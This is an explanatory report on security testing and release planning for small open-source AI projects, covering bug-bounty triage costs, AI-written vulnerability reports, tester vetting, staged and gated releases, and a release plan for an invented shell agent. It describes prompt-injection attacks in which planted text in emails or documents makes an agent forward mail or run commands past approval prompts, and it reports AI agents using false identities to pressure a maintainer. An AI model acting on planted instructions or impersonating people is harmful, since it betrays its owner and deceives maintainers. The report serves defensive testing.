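| Node.js | Loss of money from the Internet Bug Bounty | No rewards; reports still go to HackerOne |
| Google's open-source programme | Too many invalid automated reports | Product vulnerabilities paused since 1 October 2026; update promised in early 2027 |

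Three weeks after Google's announcement, Stenberg wrote that curl no longer had this problem. Google was still paying for reports when the invalid ones arrived and curl was not, which fits his suspicion about money. But the comparison is weak because Google's programme covers many projects and may attract people who submit a scanner's output without reading it.

Large companies still run bug bounties. Google paid a record $17.1 million across its programmes in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. Google can employ people to sort the reports, whereas an open bounty at a small project would leave that work to one or two volunteers.

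### The cost of triage

If a report takes h hours to check and a share v of reports is valid, a project spends h/v hours on triage for each valid finding. Assuming three hours per report, that is 60 hours when 5 percent of reports are valid and about 19 hours when 16 percent are. The 2026 guide that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) helped write gives a range of one to eight hours per report.

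| Hours per report | Triage per valid finding at 5% | Triage per valid finding at 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 hours | 6 hours |
| 3 | 60 hours | 19 hours |
| 8 | 160 hours | 50 hours |

Curl's average reward of $1,150 would have covered 60 hours of triage at about $19 an hour. If the maintainers' time was worth more than that, triaging the reports cost more than rewarding the finders.

The formula leaves out the number of reports. Suppose a project gets 100 reports one year, 5 percent of them valid, and 200 the next, 16 percent of them valid. Triage time per valid finding falls by more than two thirds, but total triage time doubles from 300 hours to 600. The project also has 32 vulnerabilities to fix instead of 5. This may be why curl's maintainers felt worse when the reports were good than when they were bad.

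A quick first check can save a lot of time. If a project receives 100 reports, 5 of them valid, and 15 minutes with the finder's test is enough to reject four fifths of the invalid ones, the quick checks take 25 hours. The 5 valid reports and 19 remaining invalid ones then take three hours each, bringing the total to 97 hours, or about 19 per valid finding. This saves as much time per valid finding as raising the share of valid reports from 5 to 16 percent. In practice, a quick check will sometimes reject a real flaw, so the finder should have a chance to respond.

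### Evidence from 120,918 bug reports

Liu and colleagues studied which bug reports maintainers confirm. They collected 120,918 reports opened between January 2024 and September 2026 in the Linux kernel and 100 other projects, picked at random from 376 popular GitHub projects. A language model labelled what AI had contributed to each report, how complete the report was and what the maintainers decided. A second model repeated the work, and three people settled the disagreements. This procedure would usually have missed cases where both models made the same mistake.

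AI use was visible in 0.7 percent of reports in 2024 and 8.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Usually a person had run into the problem and used AI to diagnose or describe it. Reports of bugs that AI had found by itself rose from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026. The real figures are probably higher, because many people don't mention using AI.

Overall, reports with AI involvement were about as likely to be valid as other reports from the same project and quarter. How people used the AI seemed to matter more. When it had helped to reproduce or test the bug, the odds of a valid verdict were 2.25 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 4.38), which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 69 percent. The odds were 1.42 times as high when AI had helped to diagnose the cause, while using it to write the report made no clear difference.

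These associations may not be causal, since people who reproduce a bug may also be more careful, or may have chosen one that is easy to prove. The verdicts also cover only reports that maintainers had decided on. About 62 percent of the AI-discovered reports had no clear verdict, and fewer than one in five received a reply within 30 days.

AI-generated tests need checking too. Maintainers rejected 8 of the 34 reproducers that the study could identify as AI-generated (23.5 percent), compared with 5.1 percent of the others. With so few cases, the true rejection rate for AI-generated reproducers could plausibly be from 12 to 40 percent. People may also be more likely to mention AI when discussing a faulty reproducer, which would exaggerate the difference.

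Liu and colleagues then tested their advice by reporting 53 bugs they had found with AI and fuzzing. Each report gave the version, a small test input, the commands to run and the resulting error. The submitters reran every test on the latest version, and a colleague checked that the fault wasn't in the test. Maintainers accepted 37 of the reports, rejected 2 and had not decided on the other 14.

That is an impressive result, but the paper's comparison exaggerates it. The paper compares the 70 percent acceptance rate with 26 percent for AI-discovered reports in the main sample, where far more reports had no verdict. Among decided reports, the acceptance rates are 95 and 68 percent, respectively. Fuzzing also tends to find bugs that are easy to demonstrate, and there was no control group, so nobody knows how many of the same 53 bugs would have been accepted in ordinary reports.

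Most of the 120,918 reports concern ordinary bugs in public issue trackers, and all the projects are popular, so private vulnerability reports to a small AI project could follow a different pattern. The advice to require a working test still seems sound, because it fits curl's experience and Google's requirements. Stenberg says that a good reproducer now takes only "a prompt or two", so a working test no longer proves that the finder made an effort. Its main use is to speed up the maintainer's check.

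### A threat model and clear report requirements

An open bounty now looks like a bad choice for a project with two or three maintainers. They can keep the private reporting form open to everyone without offering money, and put their effort into finding a few good testers. People seem to accept getting no reward when they know the project doesn't pay. After curl said it paid nothing in its security.txt, a standard file that tells finders whom to contact, no reporter questioned the lack of a reward, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*.

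Before inviting anyone, the maintainers should publish a threat model, a short description of what the software protects and from whom. Fernmail, the invented email assistant from the earlier flaw report, could manage with five lines:

- **Protects:** the owner's email, contacts and mail password.
- **Trusts:** the owner and the computer that Fernmail runs on.
- **Doesn't trust:** incoming email, attachments, web pages or anything the model writes.
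- **Promises:** no email can make Fernmail send, delete or forward a message unless the owner approves it.
- **Doesn't cover:** an attacker who already controls the owner's computer.

The promise also serves as a goal for testers, but the exclusions need more care. The dispute over Ray showed that they should fit the installation people get by following the instructions.

Report requirements can be almost as short. They should ask for the usual versions, impact and proof of concept, plus the affected part, the conditions that trigger the flaw and the expected behaviour. In the study by Liu and colleagues, failing to name the affected part had the strongest link with rejection, lowering the odds of a valid verdict by a third. Omitting the triggering conditions, expected behaviour or reproduction steps lowered the odds by roughly a fifth each.

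Two further requirements would save reading time. Each report should open with a short summary paragraph in the finder's own words, because AI-written reports often run to hundreds of lines. It should also name a contact who promises to answer questions and rerun the test. The contact can use a pseudonym, as many good researchers do.

### Checking a tester's past work

Maintainers can find candidates in the published advisories of similar projects. For example, the maintainers of a chat interface might look for people who have found permission errors in other chat interfaces. Advisories usually credit the finder, and many link to the fix, so maintainers can see what a person found without relying on a CV.

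It is better to read two or three of an applicant's past reports closely than to rely on a long list of credits, especially now that people seek advisories in famous projects to advance their careers. A maintainer can check whether the applicant explained the danger accurately, stayed within the rules and helped when the first fix failed. The maintainer can then ask someone at the project that received the report about the work, using the contact address on that project's own site because the applicant could supply a false one.

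Profiles on GitHub or LinkedIn are much weaker evidence. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents using false identities had pressured a maintainer. One operator may therefore be behind a photograph, an employment history and several accounts that vouch for one another. A video call is better evidence, but a determined person could fake that too.

A record of useful contributions doesn't prove good intentions either. In 2022 several accounts complained that Lasse Collin, the maintainer of the compression library XZ Utils, was too slow and urged him to share control. A contributor called Jia Tan, who had been sending useful changes, became a maintainer and in early 2024 released versions with a hidden back door. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it in March 2024 after noticing slightly slower logins on his machine. Nobody has publicly established who Jia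 Tan was.

If Collin had checked Jia Tan's past findings, he would have correctly concluded that Jia Tan was competent. Vetting therefore can't replace limits on access. Someone who tests open-source code on their own computer needs no special access, so most of the danger comes from what maintainers grant later, such as access to other people's private reports or permission to publish a release.

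If everyone starts with the same small task, a project also doesn't have to exclude newcomers. Some capable people have no public findings because they are students or because their employers keep their work secret, and the maintainers can judge them by their work on the task.

### From a first task to wider access

A good first task has one goal, a test installation with invented data and a limit of perhaps ten hours. For Fernmail, the goal could be to send the program an email that makes it forward a message. The tester should report what they tried even if every attempt failed, so the next person can try something else. Before starting, both sides should agree in writing on what the tester may touch and when they may publish. The safe harbour described earlier can cover the legal part.

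| Stage | What the tester can use | What justifies the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Open reporting | Public code and the private reporting form | A clear, reproducible report, or a promising application |
| First task | A test installation, a written goal and a time limit | A result the maintainers can repeat, and no testing outside the agreed limits |
| Repeat work | Harder goals and, with permission, the project's demonstration server | Several good results, prompt answers and useful comments on fixes |
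| Trusted review | Individual private reports about parts the tester knows well | No automatic next stage |

Permission to publish releases should stay separate from this ladder. A maintainer can ask a trusted tester to check a fix without giving them the password needed to publish it. Access should also end when the work does, since unused accounts are easy to forget.

If a project can recruit two testers, it should consider giving both the same first task and asking them not to compare notes, because the overlap in their findings can suggest how many flaws both missed. Suppose Ana finds 8 flaws and Ben finds 6, with 4 in common. Ben found half of Ana's flaws. If they searched independently and all the flaws were equally easy to find, Ben's 6 would be about half of the total, which suggests that there are around 12. Together they have found 10, so perhaps 2 remain.

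With numbers this small, the estimate is very rough, and it will be too low if both testers used the same AI model. The project can also compare how the testers work on the same problem, which is fairer than comparing their past credits.

### Paying for fixes as well as discoveries

If a project has a little money, a fixed fee for an agreed task is usually safer than paying per flaw. The tester gains nothing by splitting one flaw into five reports or exaggerating its severity, and the maintainers know the cost in advance. But the tester earns the same for a lazy search as for a careful one, so the project should keep the fee modest at first and give later tasks to people who did the earlier ones well.

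Fixes deserve separate rewards because maintainers' time is now scarcer than reports. When Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme, it directed people to its Patch Rewards Program, among other options. A small project could pay half of a reward when a maintainer confirms the flaw and the other half when it merges a fix with a test that would catch the flaw if it returned. Someone else can earn the second half if the finder doesn't want to write code.

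Payment should depend on a merged fix, since many proposed fixes are wrong. Liu and colleagues found that maintainers rejected or corrected about a third of the proposed fixes, even in reports they had confirmed. Contributors also shouldn't collect rewards for flaws in code they recently wrote, because that would pay them for making mistakes.

Credit costs nothing and may matter more to a beginner. A maintainer can publicly describe what the tester examined, including work that found no flaws. The tester can show this description to the next project's maintainers, giving them something better to check than a profile.

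### Outside money and free audits

A week with a specialist firm costs more than most small projects can raise, but several organisations pay for security work on open-source software. The table describes their usual approach, though funding amounts and application periods change often.

| Source | Who is likely to qualify | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| OSTIF (Open Source Technology Improvement Fund), a US non-profit | Projects that a sponsor is willing to support, mostly ones that many others depend on | An audit by an outside firm, which OSTIF arranges and manages |
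| Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation programme | Projects and foundations that it considers critical | Grants, for example to employ security staff |
| Sovereign Tech Agency, which the German government finances | Basic software that other programs build on, rather than finished applications | Paid contracts for maintenance and security work, and help with audits |
| GitHub Secure Open Source Fund | Maintainers whom GitHub selects from applicants | Training, expert advice and money ($10,000 a project at its launch in 2024) |
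| OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service | Projects that Anthropic accepts as critical | Automated findings, reproducers and some suggested patches |

These criteria favour established libraries. A training library that dozens of other projects use might appeal to the Sovereign Tech Agency, but a new chat interface with 300 users probably wouldn't. GitHub's fund seems most realistic for a small team, because it teaches maintainers to do some of the work themselves and doesn't require a sponsor who depends on the software.

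Funding for this work has grown. In March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others pledged $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, partly to help maintainers cope with AI-written reports, according to ITPro. OpenAI also runs a programme called Patch the Planet. Before accepting help from any AI company, maintainers should ask whether they will get money, finished fixes or only a list of suspected flaws.

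Free vulnerability reports can still take maintainers a lot of time to check. curl joined OSS-Scanner and in early November received 45 suspected vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reports that the team confirmed 5 of them. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, 3 were not bugs, and the change suggested in the last would have created the vulnerability it reported. If each took three hours to triage, the team would have spent 27 hours for every confirmed vulnerability. The bugs were still worth knowing about, but 11 remained unfixed when Stenberg wrote his account, and he was considering whether curl should stay in the programme.

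A project that can't get a grant could ask a company that uses its software to lend it an engineer for a week, or share the cost of an audit with similar projects that rely on the same library. Either arrangement will be easier to make if the threat model is ready, because the company or the other projects can see what the testers would examine. The maintainers should also set aside time after the testing to fix the problems it finds.

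## Restricting use before testing is complete, 2019 to 2026

Testing an agent program properly takes weeks, but people can install it on the day its code becomes public. Maintainers may therefore want to limit who uses it until testing is finished. Shellduck, an invented example, is an open-source agent that tidies files and runs shell commands on its owner's computer. Its two maintainers have a working version, a few willing testers and a growing number of strangers asking for a copy.

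AI companies have tried several ways of limiting access to new releases, mostly to keep capable models away from people who would misuse them. Shellduck's maintainers mainly want to protect users, who could lose files or passwords through an undiscovered flaw. A leak is therefore less serious for them, because it would endanger mostly the people who choose to run Shellduck, whereas a leaked copy of a dangerous model could help many criminals.

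### GPT-2 and staged release

In a staged release, a developer publishes a system in steps and studies the risks between steps. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use for fake news, impersonation and spam. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters in February, larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

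Meanwhile, four research organisations studied the model under agreements with OpenAI. The standard contract let a partner use the model only for agreed purposes and forbade passing it on. Partners had to report every four weeks and submit papers for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher. The contract limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

These measures couldn't stop anyone from training a similar model. A student at the Technical University of Munich replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish the result after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University published their own replication in August, partly to show that it was possible, while OpenAI was still withholding its largest version. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" no longer worked, because motivated people could reproduce the model from what OpenAI had already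 released.

OpenAI found little sign of misuse, but the delay may not be the reason. The company mostly watched public forums and could not see what governments or well-funded groups were doing. The model also needed a lot of human supervision to write convincing messages, so it may have been too weak to attract criminals.

Shellduck's maintainers could release its functions in stages, starting with a version that only reads files, but anyone with a coding assistant could probably add a crude shell function in an afternoon. The maintainers would also need a different contract, because few volunteers would accept unlimited liability and because a veto over publication conflicts with coordinated disclosure, which lets a finder publish after the deadline.

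*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that testers may hold back criticism if they fear losing early access, and suggests that a neutral party choose the testers. Two volunteers are unlikely to have one, but they can promise in writing that no one will lose their place for submitting a damaging report.

### LLaMA and the effect of one leak

Meta released its language model LLaMA in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access, under a licence that forbade commercial use. Within days, the full model was available to anyone on BitTorrent, where users download files from one another's computers. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that a member of the message board 4chan had shared it. In 2022, the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion had leaked in a similar way 12 days after its developer first offered it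 through a hosted service only, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Meta tried to use US copyright law to remove the copies. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) asked GitHub to act against one repository, and GitHub applied the request to that repository and all its forks (copies that other users had made), 403 in total. This did not affect copies shared over BitTorrent. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* explains that if a user formally objects to a removal, GitHub restores the material within 10 to 14 days unless the complainant goes to court. Shellduck's maintainers would have no grounds for such a request against ordinary copies, because an open-source licence permits copying.

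Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley criticised Meta's "seemingly minimal protections" in a U.S. Senate letter (2023) and asked how it had vetted applicants. Meta told Vice that its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. Better vetting might have delayed the leak, but a large group is hard to keep secure even with careful vetting. If each recipient independently has a chance ℓ of leaking the files, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is 1 − (1 − ℓ)^n. If ℓ were 2 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of a leak would be about 10 percent for 5 recipients, 45 percent for 30 and 98 percent for 200.

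Shellduck's maintainers can reasonably hope to keep a version private among five testers. If they give it to 30 people, it may leak, so they should make its default settings safe enough for a stranger to use.

### Licences, gates and identity checks

A use-restricting licence lets people download a release but forbids certain uses or excludes certain people. Stable Diffusion and BLOOM, a language model from an international research project, came with such licences in 2022, which required anyone who passed on a modified version to keep the restrictions. The Llama 4 licence, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, forbids uses such as spam and fake reviews. According to ConductAtlas's analysis of the Llama 3 version, Meta can end the licence for any breach and demand that the user delete the model. An anonymous spammer can ignore this threat, though it may worry a company with lawyers and a reputation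 to protect.

Developers on Hugging Face can gate a model, which requires users to log in, share their contact details and accept the developer's terms before downloading it. The developer can approve applicants individually or let the site approve everyone automatically. Automatic approval mainly gives the developer a list of names. Gating does not restrict copies uploaded elsewhere.

OpenAI can enforce stricter limits because its most capable models stay on its own servers. In February 2026, it started a programme giving verified users more help with security work. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities could come from someone repairing software or someone attacking it, so the text of the request isn't enough to judge it. In April, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted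 access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer security requests, for users in the highest tiers.

By November, the programme was called Daybreak Access. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, according to an OpenAI help page. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check includes government ID. The login credential on the key cannot be copied to another device, which makes accounts harder to share or steal. OpenAI can withdraw the extra access if a user removes the key from the account.

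OpenAI had to remove some users' access and ask them to reapply because of an error in its verification process. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". A person who fails the check may also find another capable model that anyone can download.

| Method | What it enforces | Who enforces it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Outsiders wait for the full system, apart from partners under contract | The developer, by keeping the files | Somebody leaks or reproduces the system |
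| Application | Only approved people can download from the developer | The developer, with takedown requests after a leak | One recipient shares the files |
| Use-restricting licence | Some people or uses have no legal permission | The copyright owner, in court if necessary | Users ignore it, or the owner can't identify them |
| Gated repository | Users must log in and accept terms before downloading | The hosting site | Someone uploads a copy elsewhere |
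| Identity-checked service | Unverified accounts can't use restricted functions | The company running the servers | Someone cheats the check, takes over an account or uses another model |

Shellduck's maintainers can't copy OpenAI's method because the software runs on users' own computers. The maintainers could make it contact a server for permission each time it starts, but anyone with the source code could delete that check. Collecting identity documents would also leave two volunteers with passport scans to protect.

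### The Open Source Definition

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation, maintains the most widely accepted definition of open source. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* does not allow a licence to discriminate against any person, group or field of use. It justifies the rule about people on the grounds that open source benefits most when the widest range of people can contribute. A licence that let only qualified testers run Shellduck would break this rule, and one that banned its use in hospitals would break the rule about fields of use.

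In *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative accuses Meta of misusing the term "open source", which it says should mean unrestricted use. A commenter on the same page complains that Llama 4's licence excludes Europeans by withholding rights to multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text).

The definition concerns licence terms, so maintainers can keep unfinished code private for as long as they like before publishing it under an open-source licence. Terms for invited testers are harder to choose, because testers who receive copies under an open-source licence may legally pass them on. A private agreement can forbid this, but then the trial version isn't open source and the maintainers shouldn't call it that. If Shellduck contains other people's code under the GNU General Public License, the maintainers can't add such a restriction when they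 hand out copies, though they can ask testers to keep the code private voluntarily.

A good argument for early publication is that outsiders can examine the code only if they can get it. Even Blumenthal and Hawley acknowledged that open access could expose vulnerabilities to a larger community that could find fixes. Private access also lets whoever controls it choose who benefits. Saini makes this complaint in *Security and Vendor response* about companies that now restrict their strongest models or offer security fixes to paying customers first. Saini accepts that their reasoning is "not obviously wrong", but points out that none of them publishes how long the public waits for those fixes. Shellduck's maintainers could be unfair in the same way, on a smaller scale, if they invited only their friends.

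Publishing software too early is hard to undo. Some popular open-source licences, such as Apache 2.0, are explicitly irrevocable, so a stricter licence for the next version doesn't affect copies of the old one. If the maintainers make a public GitHub repository private, its public forks stay public. Some of those forks may keep a flaw long after the original project has fixed it.

Early users also take risks they can't judge, and the software can put people at risk who never chose to use it, such as contacts who receive messages from a hijacked agent.

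A short private trial with a published end date seems a fair compromise. It delays outside review by a few weeks and lets the project fix the most obvious flaws before copies spread. The argument for it gets much weaker if the delay grows to a year, because outsiders then cannot check the maintainers' claims. A permanent restriction in the licence looks like the worst option, because attackers would ignore it and many Linux distributions would refuse to include the software.

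### What a small project can control

Some controls available to a small project keep unvetted people out, while others let anyone run the software but reduce the harm it can do.

| Control | Does it stop unvetted users? | How people get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Private repository | Yes, until a copy leaks | A tester shares the code |
| Invited trial | Yes, until a copy leaks | A participant shares the program |
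| Expiring test builds | Partly; an old copy stops working | Someone with the source code removes the date check |
| Source code without ready-made packages | Only those who can't or won't build it | A coding assistant builds it, or somebody publishes an unofficial package |
| Clear warnings | No | Users ignore them |
| Dangerous functions off by default | No | Users turn them on |
| Local-only network access | No, but it keeps most remote strangers from connecting to the program | The owner opens the connection, or an attack arrives through the owner's browser |

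If maintainers run a private trial from a personal GitHub account, every tester they invite to the repository can change the code. An organisation account, which can be free, lets them give testers read-only access. If they later remove a tester, GitHub deletes that person's private fork but can't delete copies on their computer. Making the repository public reveals its whole history, including any old passwords and discussions of unfixed flaws. Starting a new public repository with a clean copy of the code is safer.

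Expiring builds are useful even among honest testers because old versions with known flaws stop working. A build should warn its user a few days before it expires and should never stop halfway through moving files. A time limit may also help a company that distributes test software in the EU. Once the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act apply, unfinished software that doesn't meet the Act's requirements will be allowed only with a clear label and only for the time needed to test it.

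Releasing only the source code deters impatient users more than unskilled ones, because many people will paste the build instructions into a terminal without understanding them. The maintainers should therefore look for unofficial packages and ask whoever publishes them to keep the warnings and safe settings.

A useful warning describes the specific danger, unlike "Use at your own risk," which appears on thousands of harmless programs. Shellduck's warning could read: "This program can delete any file you can delete. Nobody outside the project has finished testing it. Run it on a spare computer." It should appear when someone first turns on shell commands, since many people never read the project page. A warning does nothing for an automated installation, as the safetensors converter showed.

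By default, Shellduck's control page should accept connections only from the same computer. The same setting would have protected many exposed Ray clusters, but the browser attack on Ray worked against developers running it locally, so the control page still needs a login. Safe settings are much easier to introduce before release. OpenClaw had to tighten access when people were already relying on it.

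### Open WebUI and a feature that was off

Open WebUI is an open-source chat interface that organisations run on their own servers. Its Direct Connections feature lets users connect to outside model servers. *Vulnerability Discovered in Open WebUI Enables Account Takeover and Remote Code Execution* (Simonovich, 2026) reports that a malicious server could run code in a user's browser and steal their login token. The attacker could then read the user's conversations, documents and saved keys. If the user had permission to create tools, the attacker could also run code on the Open WebUI server.

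The feature was off by default, according to NIST's *CVE-2025-64496 Detail*. An attack could work only if somebody turned it on and a user added the malicious server. Organisations that had never enabled the feature were therefore safe from this flaw even before it was discovered, when nobody could have warned them about it.

An administrator who enabled the feature exposed every user who could add a connection, and Simonovich notes that ordinary users needed no administrator rights to add one. Many administrators probably had a sensible reason for enabling it, such as letting staff try a new model, and no reason to expect that a model's reply could be used to take over an account. Nobody seems to have published how many installations had the feature on, so the number of people the default protected is unknown.

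The separate permission to create tools limited the damage. An attacker whose victim lacked this permission got one account rather than the server. This is a good reason to divide dangerous functions among several switches instead of one "advanced features" setting.

Simonovich reported the flaw on 8 October 2025. The first patch, on 19 October, was incomplete. Open WebUI disclosed the flaw on 7 November, and version 0.6.35 fixes it. Users who had left the feature off didn't need to do anything during the 30 days between the report and the disclosure.

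Much of Open WebUI's security depends on its other default settings, as later flaws show. An entry in GitLab's advisory database describes another way to take over accounts and notes that the software didn't turn on some of its protective browser settings by default. GitLab's *Open WebUI has a CORS misconfiguration and session validation issue* (2026) describes a flaw that was worse because the standard Docker installation ran the program with full administrator rights inside its container. A record from NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists a flaw that let a logged-in user freeze an installation that used the default settings.

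Turning off Shellduck's shell function by default would protect people who only want to tidy their files. But running commands is probably the main reason people want Shellduck, so many users will turn the function on within minutes. The maintainers should do most of their testing with it on, and should also test the setting that lets users permanently approve a type of command.

### A release plan for Shellduck

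The plan below assumes that the maintainers have already published a threat model and chosen testers based on their past work. All its numbers are judgements. No study shows that four testers are enough or that eight weeks is the right length for a source release.

| Stage | Who has access | Functions on | Testing needed to move on | What halts or reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Private trial, about 4 weeks | The maintainers and 4 testers, in a private repository | All, but only on disposable virtual machines with invented data | An AI scan of the code; two testers separately try to make planted text run an unapproved command | Any success: no new people until the fix survives the same attack and close variations |
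| 2. Invited trial, 30 days | About 30 users, with builds that expire at the end | Reading files; users can turn on shell commands and must approve each one | A new tester repeats the attack; another person follows the installation guide and checks what a stranger could reach | An unapproved command or serious loss of files: everyone turns off shell commands, and the project returns to stage 1 |
| 3. Source release, at least 8 weeks | Anyone willing to build the program | The same, with local-only network access | An outside tester examines the public version and reports what they tried; the maintainers practise releasing an urgent fix | A High or Critical flaw with no fix after 7 days: publish a version without the affected function |
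| 4. General release | Anyone, through ready-made packages | The same defaults | Repeat the main attacks before each major version | Attackers use a flaw, or a package contains malicious code: withdraw the package, publish an advisory and go back to source only until a tested fix is ready |

In the first stage, Shellduck's testers need all of its functions because they are looking for ways to combine them. The virtual machines protect the testers' own files. Four people are enough for two to work independently on the same goal while the others try different ones, and a group that small keeps the risk of a leak fairly low.

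The invited trial is better at finding accidents than attacks, because criminals have little reason to target a program with 30 users. Thirty people using Shellduck every day for 30 days provide 900 days of use. Even if they have no serious accidents, the trial doesn't rule out a rate slightly below 1 in 300 days of use, by the same calculation as for a model's clean answers. At that rate, 10,000 daily users would have around 33 serious accidents a day. The calculation assumes that every day of use carries the same risk and that people notice the accidents.

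A larger trial would give a better estimate but make a leak more likely. Thirty people seems a reasonable compromise if the build already has safe defaults. The maintainers should ask participants how often they used shell commands, because 900 days of tidying files would reveal almost nothing about those commands.

Suppose that in the third week, a participant finds that a planted instruction in a downloaded document can get a command past the approval prompt. That day, the maintainers stop inviting new people and tell all 30 users to turn off shell commands. They fix the flaw in the private repository, and the testers from the first stage try the same attack and several variations. If the fix changed how approvals work, the 30 days should start again, because the earlier weeks tested different code. A restart would be unnecessary for a change as minor as correcting a spelling mistake in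 the prompt.

Publishing the source code is the most important decision, because the maintainers can't take it back. They could keep the code that runs shell commands private during the third stage, much as OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2. But then outsiders couldn't examine the most dangerous part until ready-made packages were available to everyone. It seems better to publish all the code with shell commands off by default, provided the first two stages have gone well.

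Eight weeks without a report are not enough to justify general release, so the plan also requires an outside tester to describe what they examined. The seven-day limit in the third stage is short for volunteers, but removing a function takes much less work than repairing it.

After general release, maintainers who reverse a decision can mostly only limit further damage. On PyPI, the Python package repository, they can "yank" a faulty version. Python's standard installer then skips it unless somebody asks for that exact version, but copies already installed keep running. Shellduck could check a signed list of withdrawn versions once a day and turn off its shell function if its own version is listed. The list should only be able to turn functions off, so that anyone who stole the signing key could cause a nuisance but not run commands. Users who work offline or distrust remote switches could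 disable the check, so the maintainers would still need to publish an advisory.

The two maintainers will judge whether a finding is serious enough to stop a release that they will be eager to make after months of work. They should therefore publish the table before the trial starts. Either maintainer should be able to halt a stage alone, but restarting it should require approval from both maintainers and the tester who checked the fix.
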